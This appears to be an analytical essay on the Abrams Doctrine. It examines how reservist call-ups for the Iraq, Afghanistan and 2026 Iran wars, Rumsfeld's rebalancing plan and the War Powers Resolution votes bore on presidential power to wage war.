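Congress voted on both wars before the largest call-ups, so the votes could not have been a response to them. Members surely knew in October 2002 that a large war in Iraq would need reservists, and some may have voted with that in mind. But the vote came about three months before most of those reservists received orders.

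The Pentagon also called up reservists in small groups. From September 2001 to May 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who wanted to rely less on reservists early in a war, signed 246 deployment orders covering more than 280,000 of them, about 1,100 per order. In the Gulf War, fewer than ten orders had covered over 220,000. Local newspapers could report departures from their own towns, but no single announcement showed the size of the whole call-up.

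Reservists often had very little notice. On 9 February 2003 the Army alerted five truck companies with 976 reservists and told them to report by 14 February. *Sharing the Burden and Risk* (Adams, Alrich and colleagues, 2016), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that more than 10,000 Army Reserve soldiers had as little as three to five days' notice at the start of the Iraq war. Their communities therefore had almost no time to discuss the war before the soldiers left.

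### How many served and how many died

By the end of June 2006, the services had called up more than 531,000 reservists and deployed 378,000 of them, most of them once, according to GAO. The average call-up also grew longer, from 156 days in the Gulf War to 342 days by March 2004. The Commission on the National Guard and Reserves (2008), a panel that Congress created, counted 61.3 million days of reserve duty in fiscal 2006, equal to about 168,000 people serving all year.

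The reserve share of the force in Iraq probably peaked at 40 to 50 percent in 2005, though sources disagree. The commission put the peak at just over 33 percent, in 2004. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, gives 46 percent for 2005. An Associated Press report in the Sun Journal (2005), using numbers from the reserve components, counted 75,000 reservists among about 152,000 troops in October 2005, or 49 percent. Some of the 75,000 may have been in Kuwait, which would make 49 percent too high. The commission's figure looks too low, because Adams and colleagues found in Pentagon personnel records that the Army had as many reservists as active soldiers in the Iraq war at times in 2004 and 2005.

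The share was smaller in Afghanistan. Adams, Alrich and colleagues (2018) found in *Sharing Burden and Risk in another Theater* that reservists made up roughly 30 percent of the soldiers the Army deployed for that campaign between 2001 and 2014.

Many reservists in Iraq had combat jobs. The three Guard brigades that the Army kept at home during the Gulf War all served in Iraq in 2005. At one point that year the Guard supplied more than half of the combat forces there, a larger share than in either world war. Reservists in support units were in danger too, because insurgents attacked supply convoys and checkpoints.

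Reservists' share of the deaths rose quickly. The figure for all of 2003 comes from the Herald-Standard's *Guardsmen, reservists bearing growing share of death toll* and covers only the Army's reservists. The other figures are from the Pentagon, via the Associated Press.

| Period in Iraq | Reservists' share of US military deaths |
|---|---|
| Invasion, spring 2003 | 10 percent |
| March–December 2003 | 14 percent (Army only) |
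| 2004 | 20 percent |
| January–September 2005 | 36 percent |
| August–September 2005 | 56 percent |

By early October 2005, 488 reservists had died in Iraq, a quarter of all US military deaths in the war. Their share of deaths probably fell after that, because the Army planned to cut the number of Guard brigades in Iraq from seven to two in 2006. A later tally by the website Military Families lists 910 reservist deaths, about a fifth of the 4,410 deaths that the Congressional Research Service counts for the main phase of the war. If that tally is right, reservists accounted for about 17 percent of the deaths after October 2005.

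### Costs at home

Employers lost workers for a year or more, often without enough warning, and governors lost part of the force they use in disasters. As of May 2004, the Army had alerted, mobilized or deployed 81 percent of Idaho's Army National Guard, which normally helps fight summer fires, according to the Center for American Progress' *America's National Guard and Reserve by the Numbers*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Foreign Fights Sapping the Guard* (2005) reports that at least 70,000 Guard soldiers were away on federal missions in October 2005.

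When Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, about 35 percent of Louisiana's National Guard was in Iraq. Small Wars Journal's *The Hidden Subsidy of the Citizen Soldier* (2026), an essay by an Army Reserve officer, cites a confidential Pentagon report that called the Guard's depletion a major factor in the slow response. Other states sent Guard troops to help, so the 35 percent figure overstates how much help Louisiana lost.

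Many reservists are police officers, firefighters or paramedics in civilian life. *A Hidden Cost of War*, a statistical study in the journal *Public Choice*, found that the call-ups after the invasion of Iraq significantly increased the time emergency services took to reach accidents in the United States. It attributes this partly to the difficulty of replacing highly specialized workers and partly to legal restrictions. Federal law generally entitles reservists to their old jobs when they return, so a fire department may be reluctant to hire a permanent replacement.

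Deploying reservists who worked as paramedics burdened people with no connection to the military, but it probably did little to make them think about Iraq. Someone who waits longer for an ambulance is unlikely to know that a paramedic is in Baghdad. The Abrams Doctrine depends on people connecting the burden to the war, which was much easier when a neighbor left or died.

The Small Wars Journal essay argues that the public rarely saw even the deaths broken down by component. That seems overstated, since the Associated Press broke them down this way, as did the Los Angeles Times' *A Mounting Toll* when the total reached 2,000. In March 2005 the Population Reference Bureau (2005), a research organization, described a growing public debate about the reliance on reservists, in which some analysts called longer call-ups a "back-door" draft. People noticed the call-ups, but much of this debate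 was about whether the Pentagon was treating reservists fairly, and someone could think it was not and still support the war.

### Volunteers, longer service and contractors

The Pentagon found several ways to get more from the people it had. In 2002 it told the services three times to make as much use as possible of volunteers, who did not count against its ceilings or the two-year limit on partial mobilization. The Army also filled gaps by moving people between units. Of 110,000 Army Reserve soldiers mobilized by May 2004, more than 27,000, about a quarter, went with a unit they did not normally train with. This weakens the idea that a call-up takes a whole unit from one town.

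The services could also keep people longer. Under the Army's "stop-loss" policy, reservists could not leave the service from the day their unit received its alert until 90 days after it came off active duty, a period that could last two years or more. Based on normal departure rates, GAO estimated that at least 20,800 of the 130,000 Army reservists then on duty would have left each year without the policy. The Army also lengthened its tours in Iraq and Afghanistan from six months to twelve.

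Repeat call-ups required a change of policy. In 2001 the Pentagon applied the 24-month limit on partial mobilization to each person's total service across all call-ups. By June 2004 about 30,000 reservists had reached the limit, and GAO warned that the Pentagon could run out of people. Counting each call-up separately would provide an "essentially unlimited flow of forces". In January 2007, as Bush sent more troops to Iraq, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made that change and limited each call-up to a year. The cumulative limit had been the strictest one on using reservists, but the Pentagon could drop it without asking Congress because it was the Pentagon's own rule.

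Active troops also spent less time at home between tours. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of the U.S. Military's Ability to Sustain an Occupation* (2005) calculated that cutting this time from two years to one let the Pentagon keep 45,000 more people in and around Iraq. Congress later paid for a larger active Army, which grew from about 480,000 people in 2001 to about 566,000 in 2010.

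Contractors were probably the most important substitute. As reservists helping to run the Army's mobilization bases at home approached the 24-month limit, the Army began to replace many of them with civilians and contractors. It did something similar overseas on a far larger scale. In a 2008 report, *Contractors' Support of U.S. Operations in Iraq*, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that at least 190,000 people were working on US-funded contracts in and around Iraq, about one for every member of the US forces there. The ratio in the Gulf War had been about 1 to 55. In early 2012, the Pentagon had about 117,000 contractors and fewer than 90,000 troops in Afghanistan, according to Congressional Research Service figures.

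Many contractors drove trucks, supplied fuel, cooked or maintained equipment, the kind of work the Army had moved into the reserves in the 1970s. Some did not replace soldiers, because they rebuilt Iraqi power plants and schools or provided comforts on bases that the Army could have cut back. The 190,000 contractors were more than twice the number of reservists in Iraq at the 2005 peak.

Contractors weaken the doctrine because a president can hire them with money from Congress, without calling up reservists. Only about a fifth of those in Iraq were Americans, so most had no hometown in the United States where people would notice their absence. Their deaths were also easier to overlook. The Congressional Research Service's casualty table has columns for service members and Defense Department civilians, but none for contractors.

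### Did the need for reservists restrain the wars?

Adams and colleagues concluded that without reservists the United States could not have fought in Iraq while meeting its other commitments and keeping an all-volunteer force. They wrote for a Pentagon board that represents the reserves, but the Congressional Budget Office's figures support their conclusion. The Army and Marine Corps had 41 active combat brigades at the start of 2004. If each brigade spent two years at home for every year abroad, about 14 could be deployed at a time. Afghanistan took two and other missions about four, leaving eight for Iraq, where the Pentagon was using 16 to 18.

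With only one year at home between deployments, the same active units could have kept 14 or 15 brigades in Iraq. The force therefore depended on reservists for combat partly because the Pentagon was unwilling to deploy its regulars even more often. It probably depended on them more for support, although contractors could do some of that work.

The military's dependence on reservists did little to restrain the start of either war. In September 2001 the country had just been attacked, and almost nobody in Congress opposed using force. A year later Bush, who already had the power to call up reservists, comfortably won the vote on Iraq.

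The evidence is stronger that a shortage of troops limited the size of the wars. In 2003 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States could sustain 67,000 to 106,000 troops in Iraq. The Pentagon kept 160,000 to 180,000 in and around the country for the next two and a half years, so it clearly did not treat the estimate as a limit. But recruiting and readiness suffered as a result. The Army National Guard missed its recruiting goals in 2003 and 2004, and by June 2005 it was 19,000 people short of its authorized strength. In December 2004 the chief of the Army Reserve, Lieutenant General James Helmly, warned the Army's chief of staff that his force was close to breaking.

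The strain still limited the Army in 2007, when Bush sent five more brigades to Baghdad. The Army could keep them there only by lengthening active soldiers' tours to 15 months, and it had no fresh brigades to replace them, which was one reason the increase ended in 2008. The war in Iraq also limited the number of US troops in Afghanistan. Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in December 2007 that the United States did what it could in Afghanistan and what it must in Iraq. By mid-2010, as troops left Iraq, the US force in Afghanistan had grown to about two and a half times its size at the end of 2008.

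More reservists might have eased this shortage, so their limited availability affected the size of both wars. That limit was military and would have existed even if nobody outside the Pentagon had noticed a call-up. The doctrine is also supposed to impose a political limit.

The best evidence for that claim is the effect of local losses. In early August 2005, about 20 Marines serving with an Ohio-based reserve battalion died within three days near Haditha, Iraq, and their deaths made national news. That year, polls began to show that fairly steady majorities thought the war had been a mistake. In *The Electoral Cost of War* (2007), Karol and Miguel compared states with different numbers of dead and wounded and estimated that casualties lost Bush nearly 2 percent of the national vote in 2004. Reserve units recruit locally, so their losses may have had an especially strong effect. But that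 estimate covers all casualties, not just reservists, and Bush won the election.

Opposition to the war kept growing after 2005 while reservists' share of the deaths probably fell, which suggests that people were reacting mainly to the total losses and the lack of progress, more than to the use of reservists. Voters gave Democrats control of Congress in November 2006, and two months later Bush announced that he was sending more troops.

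In the spring of 2007, Congress passed a funding bill with a timetable for withdrawal from Iraq, but Bush vetoed it and his opponents lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Senator Jim Webb of Virginia proposed guaranteeing troops, including reservists, a minimum time at home between tours, which would have made it hard to keep so many people in Iraq. His proposal won 56 votes in September 2007, four short of the 60 it needed. US troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, under an agreement that Bush had signed with the Iraqi government in 2008, and stayed in Afghanistan until 2021.

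The reserves may even have helped prolong these wars. Lieutenant General James Lovelace, the Army's operations chief, said the Army had relied on them heavily in 2005 to give active divisions time to reorganize before going back. The Commission on the National Guard and Reserves believed that the country would have needed a draft without them. Using reservists allowed Bush to avoid a draft, which would have required a new law and affected many more families. President Johnson had made the opposite choice in 1965, using the draft to avoid calling up reservists. Without reservists or a draft, Bush would probably have had to fight a smaller war in Iraq or leave sooner.

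## Rumsfeld's plan to start wars without reservists

On 9 July 2003, while the Pentagon was calling up reservists for Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the services to reorganize so that future rapid operations would need no involuntary call-ups in their first 15 days. If they had done this fully, a president could have started such an operation and fought for two weeks before ordering any reservists to leave their civilian jobs.

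### The questions of 2002

On 29 March 2002, Rumsfeld asked General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, why the Army kept such a large share of some types of unit in the reserves, according to Reynolds's Army War College paper *Reserve Components and the National Will* (2003). Rumsfeld complained "that no matter what we do, we have to activate people". Myers agreed that the military could not do some of its day-to-day work without a call-up.

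Civil affairs was the extreme case, because almost all the Army's civil affairs soldiers were reservists. Planners had expected to need such specialists only in the later phases of a major war, according to the Department of Defense's *Review of Reserve Component Contributions to National Defense* (2002), but the missions of the 1990s required them constantly. The review listed the Abrams Doctrine among the causes of the heavy use of reservists. It recommended that active forces lead the early stages of smaller operations and that reservists take over more of the work once it became predictable.

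Rumsfeld took the theory about Abrams as fact. In an interview with Time, he said that officials had deliberately put certain skills almost entirely in the reserves so that any military action "would have to be supported broadly". In a passage that Joyner's blog post *Rummy Speaks Out* reproduces, he said the trouble was that the military kept needing those same people. He thought it disrespectful to call them up every year. He did not object to the idea that a war should have broad support, but he proposed removing the arrangement meant to ensure it.

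In November 2002 Rumsfeld asked for a list of skills that the services should move back to active duty. The buildup for the invasion of Iraq delayed the work.

### The memorandum of July 2003

macawman (2003), in *Guard, Reserves To Be Reorganized*, a post on a military forum, reproduces a Washington Times report on the three-page memorandum. Rumsfeld called the matter one "of the utmost urgency" and gave the services until the end of the month to produce plans. Besides the 15-day rule, he wanted them to limit involuntary call-ups to one year in every six. They were to look first at skills that were in high demand and mostly in the reserves. They were also to consider whether civilians, contractors or technology could do some of the work.

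Rumsfeld's spokesman, Larry Di Rita, said the aim was to avoid having to "call up a lot of reserves" every time the United States wanted to act. Supporters of the Abrams Doctrine want nearly the opposite.

The 15-day rule applied only to involuntary call-ups, so reservists could still take part from the first day if they volunteered. Rumsfeld wanted the services to encourage volunteering with incentives such as higher pay. The Air Force could follow the rule fairly easily because reserve volunteers already supplied 15 to 25 percent of the capability in its expeditionary forces.

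The number of people involved was small. The Department of Defense's *Rebalancing Forces* (2004), a report on how the services were responding, cites an analysis of the first 15 days of a hypothetical rapid operation, which found that the existing force would need about 9,000 early involuntary call-ups. More than 180,000 reservists were on duty at the time. But a president would have had to call up those 9,000 at the start, when a public argument might still have affected the decision to fight.

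Under the one-year-in-six rule, the services should use no more than about 17 percent of the reservists in any specialty each year. The Selected Reserve then had around 880,000 members, so a sixth was about 147,000. The Pentagon expected to need 100,000 to 150,000 reservists at a time for the next three to five years. If the services could match people to jobs, the rule would protect individuals from frequent call-ups while letting the Pentagon keep nearly as many reservists on duty as it wanted, indefinitely.

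### Which jobs moved

The Pentagon called the reorganization "rebalancing". By its count, the services changed about 10,000 military posts in fiscal 2003 and were changing about 20,000 in fiscal 2004, and the fiscal 2005 budget funded another 20,000. These totals include changes within the active and reserve components as well as transfers between them. The table lists some of the larger or clearer examples from the Pentagon's report.

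| Service | Change | Posts | Effect on call-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Army | Lower-priority posts become fuel, water, medical, transport, military police and similar posts, fiscal 2004–2009 | 5,600 | More support without a call-up |
| Army National Guard | Field artillery posts become military police posts, fiscal 2004 | 2,000 | More reservists to share the call-ups |
| Army reserve components | Other posts become military police, transport, supply and medical posts, from fiscal 2005 | Over 4,000 | More reservists to share the call-ups |
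| Navy | New active posts for guarding ships and ports | Over 7,200 | More security without a call-up |
| Navy | Vacant and other reserve posts become active posts for medics with Marine combat units, fiscal 2004 | 525 | More medics without a call-up |
| Marine Corps | Three new active companies take on part of the work of directing naval gunfire and air strikes, fiscal 2003–2005 | Not given | Reserve share falls from 100 to 45 percent |

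The Navy and Marine Corps did move some work to full-time forces. The Navy also kept an active construction battalion it had planned to close, and instead closed several reserve construction units, so that active sailors could do the construction work for the first 60 days of a war.

The Army, which mattered most for the doctrine, mainly reorganized within each component. Its plans added about 5,600 posts in scarce support specialties to the active component, but also more than 6,000 to the reserve components. Turning Guard artillery soldiers into military police would mean fewer call-ups for each military policeman, but it did not reduce the Army's dependence on the reserves for police.

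Only the 10,000 posts for fiscal 2003 were finished when the Pentagon published these figures in January 2004, and it is unclear how many of the other 40,000 followed. In 2005 the Army was pursuing a larger effort, moving 100,000 soldiers out of fields such as artillery, air defense and armor and into military police, fuel and water supply, civil affairs and other scarce specialties, according to AFCEA's *New Combat Realities Forge New Force*. By about 2009 the Army had also finished adding 65,000 active soldiers, and its chief of staff, General George Casey, told Defense Media Network that rebalancing was making good progress.

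The Army appears to have kept depending on reserve support units. In 2003, 70 percent of its logistical units were in the reserve components, according to Government Executive. Comparable figures for later years are hard to find, but the Army Reserve alone still has nearly all of the Army's capacity for hauling bulk fuel by road, though the Army had promised to add fuel units to the active component. After the reorganization, a president could probably have begun more small operations without a call-up, but a long ground war would still have needed reservists.

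Contractors, allied troops and foreign workers made a difference sooner, reducing the need for reserve support units in the second rotation to Iraq by 35 percent, according to the Pentagon's report. The Air Force was meanwhile spending $351.7 million on commercial technology to guard its bases, which it expected to replace up to 3,000 security posts. Substitutes like these reduce the need for reservists without adding full-time troops.

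### Speed, fairness and cost

The best argument for the plan was speed. Most reserve units took one to three months to mobilize, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rumsfeld Plan Would Deemphasize Reserves*, and Army officials said only a force made up almost entirely of active soldiers could be ready for war in 15 days. Opponents replied that many reserve units could move much faster than Rumsfeld believed. Some of the delay was paperwork, and by late 2003 the Pentagon had cut the longest time between a commander's request and a reservist's mobilization from 123 days to 93, mostly by identifying and approving units faster.

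In November 2002, Thomas Hall, the assistant secretary of defense for reserve affairs, told reporters that repeated call-ups were overburdening military police and civil affairs reservists (DVIDS, *Military Looks at 'Rebalancing' Reserve Component, Active Force*, 2002). *Reserve, Active Components Will 'Rebalance'* (Garamone, 2003) cites Hall's figures on the cuts after the Gulf War, which took 34 percent of the active force but only 25 percent of the reserves. The cuts left fewer active troops for the new missions.

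Pentagon data suggest that the unfairness was real but limited. About 16,000 reservists, a small fraction of the Selected Reserve, had served more than once in the operations after September 11. The burden fell heavily on a few specialties. In about two years, the services called up 56 percent of reserve civil affairs officers and 69 percent of enlisted reservists in law enforcement.

They also called up 86 percent of the enlisted reservists who guarded bases, although the reserves had only 30 percent of the people in that specialty. Rumsfeld's explanation, that the military had put the necessary skills almost entirely in the reserves, therefore explains only part of the problem. Guards were scarce because the Pentagon suddenly needed far more of them, and moving posts between the reserves and the active force could not fix the shortage without more people or fewer missions.

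Officials who opposed Rumsfeld's plan told the Los Angeles Times that one active civil affairs unit would cost as much as three in the reserves. Reservists often brought useful skills from their civilian jobs, whereas the Army would have to train active soldiers from scratch. The same savings had attracted Laird to the reserves in 1970.

Major General Richard Alexander, the president of the National Guard's association, told Government Executive that the change would make it more likely that "a particular administration will take us to war", instead of the nation going as a whole. He added that a Guard with fewer missions would lose relevance, and with it resources. His organization therefore had a financial reason to oppose the change, though his warning about presidents may still have been right.

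In November 2003 a group of legislators complained to President Bush, in a *Letter to the President Regarding Force Levels* (2003), that the country was relying too heavily on reservists. They asked for many more active troops and revised missions for the Guard and Reserve. They were responding to strain on the people who served, which is a form of public pressure. But the larger full-time force they wanted as relief would also have let presidents do more without a call-up.

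### The War College debate

*The Total Force Policy and Effective Force* (2004), an Army War College paper by Lieutenant Colonel Chris Downey, an Army Reserve officer, is one of the fullest arguments against the plan. Downey contends that rebalancing would be an unacknowledged reversal of the Total Force policy. If the Pentagon could not alert reservists before an operation began, they would arrive too late for the main fighting in any short war; the invasion of Iraq had reached Baghdad in about three weeks. Reservists would become an occupation force that followed the active Army and cleaned up after it.

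Downey also doubted that the active Army could do the early support work itself. Opening ports, receiving troops and setting up supply lines would require converting the equivalent of a division or more of combat soldiers to support, which he estimated would reduce the Army's ground combat power by at least a tenth. Yet the Army was using its extra people to create more combat brigades, which he took as evidence that it did not really intend to give up that combat power.

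He thought the political effect would be worse. A president could send a division or more abroad "by a virtual executive fiat" before most Americans noticed any effect on their own towns. The danger was real but not entirely new, since the deployment to Saudi Arabia in 1990 had begun two weeks before the call-up. The 15-day rule would have made such a gap a planning standard.

Downey believed that using the reserves early gives a war national urgency and so makes it short and decisive. He did not claim that call-ups prevent wars. He knew of no case in which one had, and he doubted that a call-up would have stopped the escalation in Vietnam. His main evidence was that the United States had won quickly with reservists in the Gulf, the Balkans, Afghanistan and Iraq, and had lost slowly without them in Vietnam. But he was writing in March 2004, when the fall of Baghdad still looked like the end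 of a war. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan both went on for years with reservists throughout, which contradicted his claim that using them early makes wars short and decisive.

Not all reservists agreed with him. Reynolds, a lieutenant colonel in the National Guard, had argued a year earlier that the country needed a larger active force. He thought the news media had become a serious means of building public support for a war, so call-ups were no longer the way to do it. That is plausible, but the doctrine depends on the public making sacrifices for a war, and news coverage can build support without requiring any from most people.

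In December 2003 the War College brought together 75 officers and officials to discuss, among other things, whether to revise the Abrams Doctrine. *Rebalancing the Force* (Lindemann, Traylor and colleagues, 2003) reports that the participants agreed unanimously on preserving the bond between the military and the public but were less sure what created it. They recommended keeping the Total Force policy and replacing the word "mobilization" with "transition to active duty", to encourage a mindset suited to rapid operations. A call-up under that name would sound more routine and would be less likely to make people ask what the war was for.

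### Routine call-ups

The Pentagon's second approach was to make reservists easier to call up. Its January 2004 report proposed a "continuum of service" in which people could move between full-time and part-time duty and serve any number of days a year. This would bring in more volunteers, reducing the need for involuntary call-ups. The Pentagon also wanted the law's description of the reserves' purpose to reflect their role in daily operations, since it still referred to a planned mobilization.

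In March 2004 Rumsfeld still called the balance between active and reserve forces "clearly out of whack", according to Government Executive's *Rumsfeld memo raises Guard, Reserve training and pay issues*. Robert Gates, who succeeded him in late 2006, concentrated on making reservists' service bearable.

In January 2007, Gates cut the maximum length of a call-up from 18 months to one year and announced that the services would call up whole units instead of managing reservists individually, according to the Department of Defense. Hall said that families and employers would not accept 18 to 21 months at a time over a long war, the National Guard reported. The goal remained five years at home for each year on duty, but the Pentagon warned that it would recall some units sooner. Philpott (2007) pointed out in *Call-up policy not a hard sell* that Gates had also dropped the 24-month limit on total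 time mobilized, which made hundreds of thousands of people who had already served liable to be called up again.

Shorter, more regular tours suited an operational reserve, one that serves in rotation. Arnold Punaro, who chaired the congressional commission on the reserves, said that the Guard had once been a force to be "dusted off once in a lifetime", according to DVIDS. His commission concluded in January 2008 that there was "no reasonable alternative" to relying on reservists even more, as quoted in beSpacific's *Report From the Commission on the National Guard and Reserves*. Supporters of the reserves mostly welcomed this. *An Indispensable Force*, a later think-tank report by Nagl and Sharp, urged the government to speed up the change. Reserve leaders had feared in 2003 that the Pentagon would stop needing them, and regular deployments addressed that fear.

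The legal basis for these deployments was still mostly the emergency that President Bush had declared after September 11. Congress provided another in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2012, which President Obama signed on 31 December 2011. Its new section 12304b allowed preplanned call-ups without a national emergency or a finding by the president. The services could now use reservists for rotations abroad even if the wars ended and the emergency lapsed.

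Making reservists easier to call up can weaken the check on war as much as doing without them. Suppose one president has enough active-duty truck companies for an operation, and another has too few but can add reserve companies through an existing emergency or a line in the budget. The second president still depends on reservists, but neither has to explain to the public why the country needs them.

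Downey had seen this danger in the promise of predictable tours, which he compared to a Trojan horse. He asked whether war should ever be "a routine event for the citizens of a republic". Predictability is better for reservists, who can warn their employers and arrange care for their children. But much of the political force of a call-up comes from the disruption it causes, and each improvement in notice, tour length and rotation reduces that disruption.

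Once a war is under way, fighting it without reservists spares their towns absences and deaths, while an operational reserve spreads them across more towns over the years. Those losses can still turn people against a war, as the deaths of the Ohio Marines may have done in 2005. Routine access to reservists therefore weakens the check on war mainly at the start, when the doctrine's supporters most want the public to pay attention.

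## The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, without a vote in Congress authorizing the war. President Donald Trump first estimated that the war would last four to six weeks. In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start, and the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, is the newest test of the Abrams Doctrine because reservists served in it from its first days.

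### Tanker crews and other reservists

A long bombing campaign needs tankers, the aircraft that refuel others in flight. Part-time units own about 60 percent of the Air Force's KC-135s, its most common tanker. Small Wars Journal counts 163 in the Air National Guard, 62 in the Air Force Reserve and 151 on active duty. These figures exclude the newer KC-46 and don't show which aircraft went to the war.

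The same essay concludes that the country could not sustain the operation without reservists. That is probably right for a campaign that hit more than 3,000 targets in less than two weeks, since the active tankers also had to serve US forces everywhere else. But 151 active KC-135s could have supported a smaller campaign, so the need for reservists limits the size of an air war more than a president's ability to start one.

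National Guard tanker wings from Kansas, New Hampshire and Mississippi deployed around the start of the war. Mississippi also sent an airlift wing and a special forces battalion. Wisconsin's Army National Guard was operating in Kuwait and Iraq, and the Army Reserve's 103rd Expeditionary Sustainment Command, a supply headquarters, was already in the region.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said on 2 March that Vermont's 158th Fighter Wing had mobilized for the US operation in Venezuela and then took its F-35s across the Atlantic "instead of going home" (quoted in Goheen, *Guard Units Contribute to Epic Fury*). The pilots and mechanics had therefore been called away from their civilian jobs for a reason unrelated to Iran. The military could then send them to the war with Iran, apparently without needing a new public decision.

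Other reservists did leave home for this war. Caine said that tanker and transport crews had "stepped right out of their civilian jobs", but the public learned little about how many reservists were called up. In a letter of 5 March, the head of the Air National Guard said only that "thousands" of Guard members had mobilized and deployed, some on tours that began in 2025, according to Task & Purpose's *Air National Guard general says Iran operation demonstrates 'wartime readiness'* (2026). Goheen wrote for the National Guard's association that the White House and the Pentagon had released little about the Guard's part.

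Neither Caine's remarks nor the letter, as reported, specified the legal authority for the call-ups. Several authorities would have allowed them without a vote in Congress, including the emergency declared in 2001, the preplanned call-up and volunteer orders.

### The first deaths

The first Americans to die in the war were reservists. A drone killed soldiers of the 103rd at the port of Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to *America's Guard and Reserve at the Front Edge of Conflict* by Hashem, a retired general who runs an association for reservists. He stresses that the soldiers were "already forward" when the war began and had not been waiting for a call-up.

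On 12 March a KC-135 crashed in western Iraq, killing all six people aboard. Hashem says the aircraft and its crew came from the Ohio Air National Guard. Small Wars Journal names three of the dead as members of Ohio's 121st Air Refueling Wing and does not say where the others served, so three is the safer figure for the Ohio Guard's dead. The six deaths in the crash and the seven that Task & Purpose had reported a few days earlier add up to 13, the number of US service members killed by early May. Reservists therefore made up a large part of the early losses.

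People outside the affected towns could easily have missed this. Small Wars Journal reports that the Pentagon counts mobilized reservists as "active duty" in its casualty reports and does not publish deaths by component during a war. The Pentagon keeps the data and could publish them.

### Does a ceasefire stop the 60-day clock?

Trump reported the attack to Congress on 2 March, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit fell on 1 May. A Senate resolution to end the war sooner got 47 votes in March, and another failed 47 to 50 on 30 April, with two Republicans in favor, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026).

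The United States and Iran had by then agreed to a ceasefire, which Trump ordered on 7 April. On 30 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the two countries had not exchanged fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated". CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) quotes both men.

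Trump had used 36 of his 60 days by 7 April. If the clock had only paused, he would have had 24 days left when fighting resumed, but if the hostilities had ended, he could claim another 60.

The argument makes some sense if a war really ends on its fortieth day, because there are no hostilities left to remove troops from, and a new war years later should start a new count. But in this case more than 50,000 US troops stayed in the region, the Navy was enforcing a blockade, and Hegseth said the troops could resume the attack "at the push of a button". Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, said he did not think the law supported Hegseth's reading. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, thought Hegseth had left himself "some wiggle room".

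Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) gives the fullest reply. It first cites the 1973 House committee report, which defined hostilities to include "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there is a clear danger of armed conflict. Under that definition, the war had plainly not ended. But Congress left the definition out of the law, and since 1975 the executive branch has used a narrower one that requires US units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile forces.

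The second part of the reply is that the fighting met even the narrower definition. On 19 April a US destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian cargo ship, which marines then seized. On 4 May US forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats. Caine said the next day that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire began. The cargo ship is a weak example of an exchange of fire, and the clash of 4 May came after the letter. Caine's count is stronger evidence, unless nearly all those attacks happened in the few days before he spoke.

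The blockade is the best evidence against Trump's claim, because it was continuous. The Supreme Court held during the Civil War that proclaiming a blockade is conclusive evidence of a state of war, and Justice Department lawyers have called a blockade "a belligerent act". Trump said "We're in a war" at a political event on the day he sent the letter.

Earlier presidents had also divided one conflict into several. In 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported its clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf as separate incidents, each with its own 60-day limit. The Biden administration did the same with strikes on Iranian-backed militias in 2023 and 2024. But both conflicts were much smaller, and neither included a blockade.

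Trump's letter did not repeat the argument, made for Libya in 2011 and the boat strikes of 2025, that attacks with little risk to Americans are not hostilities. That argument would have been very hard to maintain after 13 deaths.

The ceasefire argument helped the administration in July. Trump notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on July 7, and the administration treated the resumption as the start of a new 60-day period, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). Critics in both parties objected, Wilkins (2026) reports in *'Not How It Works'*. One conservative told him that the law does not give a president "a 'free' 60 days".

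Even by this reasoning, Trump exceeded the time limit. His report was due on 9 July, so the second period ended on 7 September. The 30 extra days that the law allows for withdrawal would have ended on 7 October, but the strikes continued beyond both dates.

### Congress votes to end the war

Congress voted on the war far more often than on most earlier wars. The table lists the main votes on ending it, drawn mostly from IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026) and the Associated Press's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026).

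| Date in 2026 | State of the war | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Ceasefire, with a US blockade | Senate rejects a resolution, 47–50 |
| Early June | Exchanges of fire every few days | House passes a resolution |
| 23 June | Six days after the two countries sign a memorandum meant to end the war | Senate adopts the House's resolution, 50–48 |
| 23 July | US strikes have resumed | House passes a second resolution, 214–208; Senate rejects a similar one, 47–49 |
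| 15 September | Strikes continue | House passes a third, 220–204 |
| 24 September | Strikes continue | Senate rejects a House resolution, 49–50 |
| 19 November | After the midterm elections | Senate rejects the resolution the House passed in September, 48–51 |

Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* that in June both chambers directed a president to remove forces from hostilities for the first time since 1973. They did so by concurrent resolution, whose legal force has been in doubt since the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot bind the executive branch by votes that bypass the president.

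The White House said such resolutions lacked the force of law, and it did not change its strategy. DeCamp (2026) correctly notes in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* that the later defeats did not repeal the June resolution, but this made no practical difference. Trump could have vetoed a joint resolution, as he did in 2019 when Congress tried to end US involvement in the war in Yemen.

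The Senate majority was also fragile. Two Republican supporters of the war missed the June vote, and Senator Bill Cassidy, who had voted to end it, switched sides after a briefing by administration officials. Senator Thom Tillis voted to end the war in September, complaining that the administration had told Congress too little, but voted the other way in November. ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026) reports that Senator Jon Husted, who was in a close race for reelection, called for a quick end to the war so that gasoline prices could fall. He voted against the resolution two days later.

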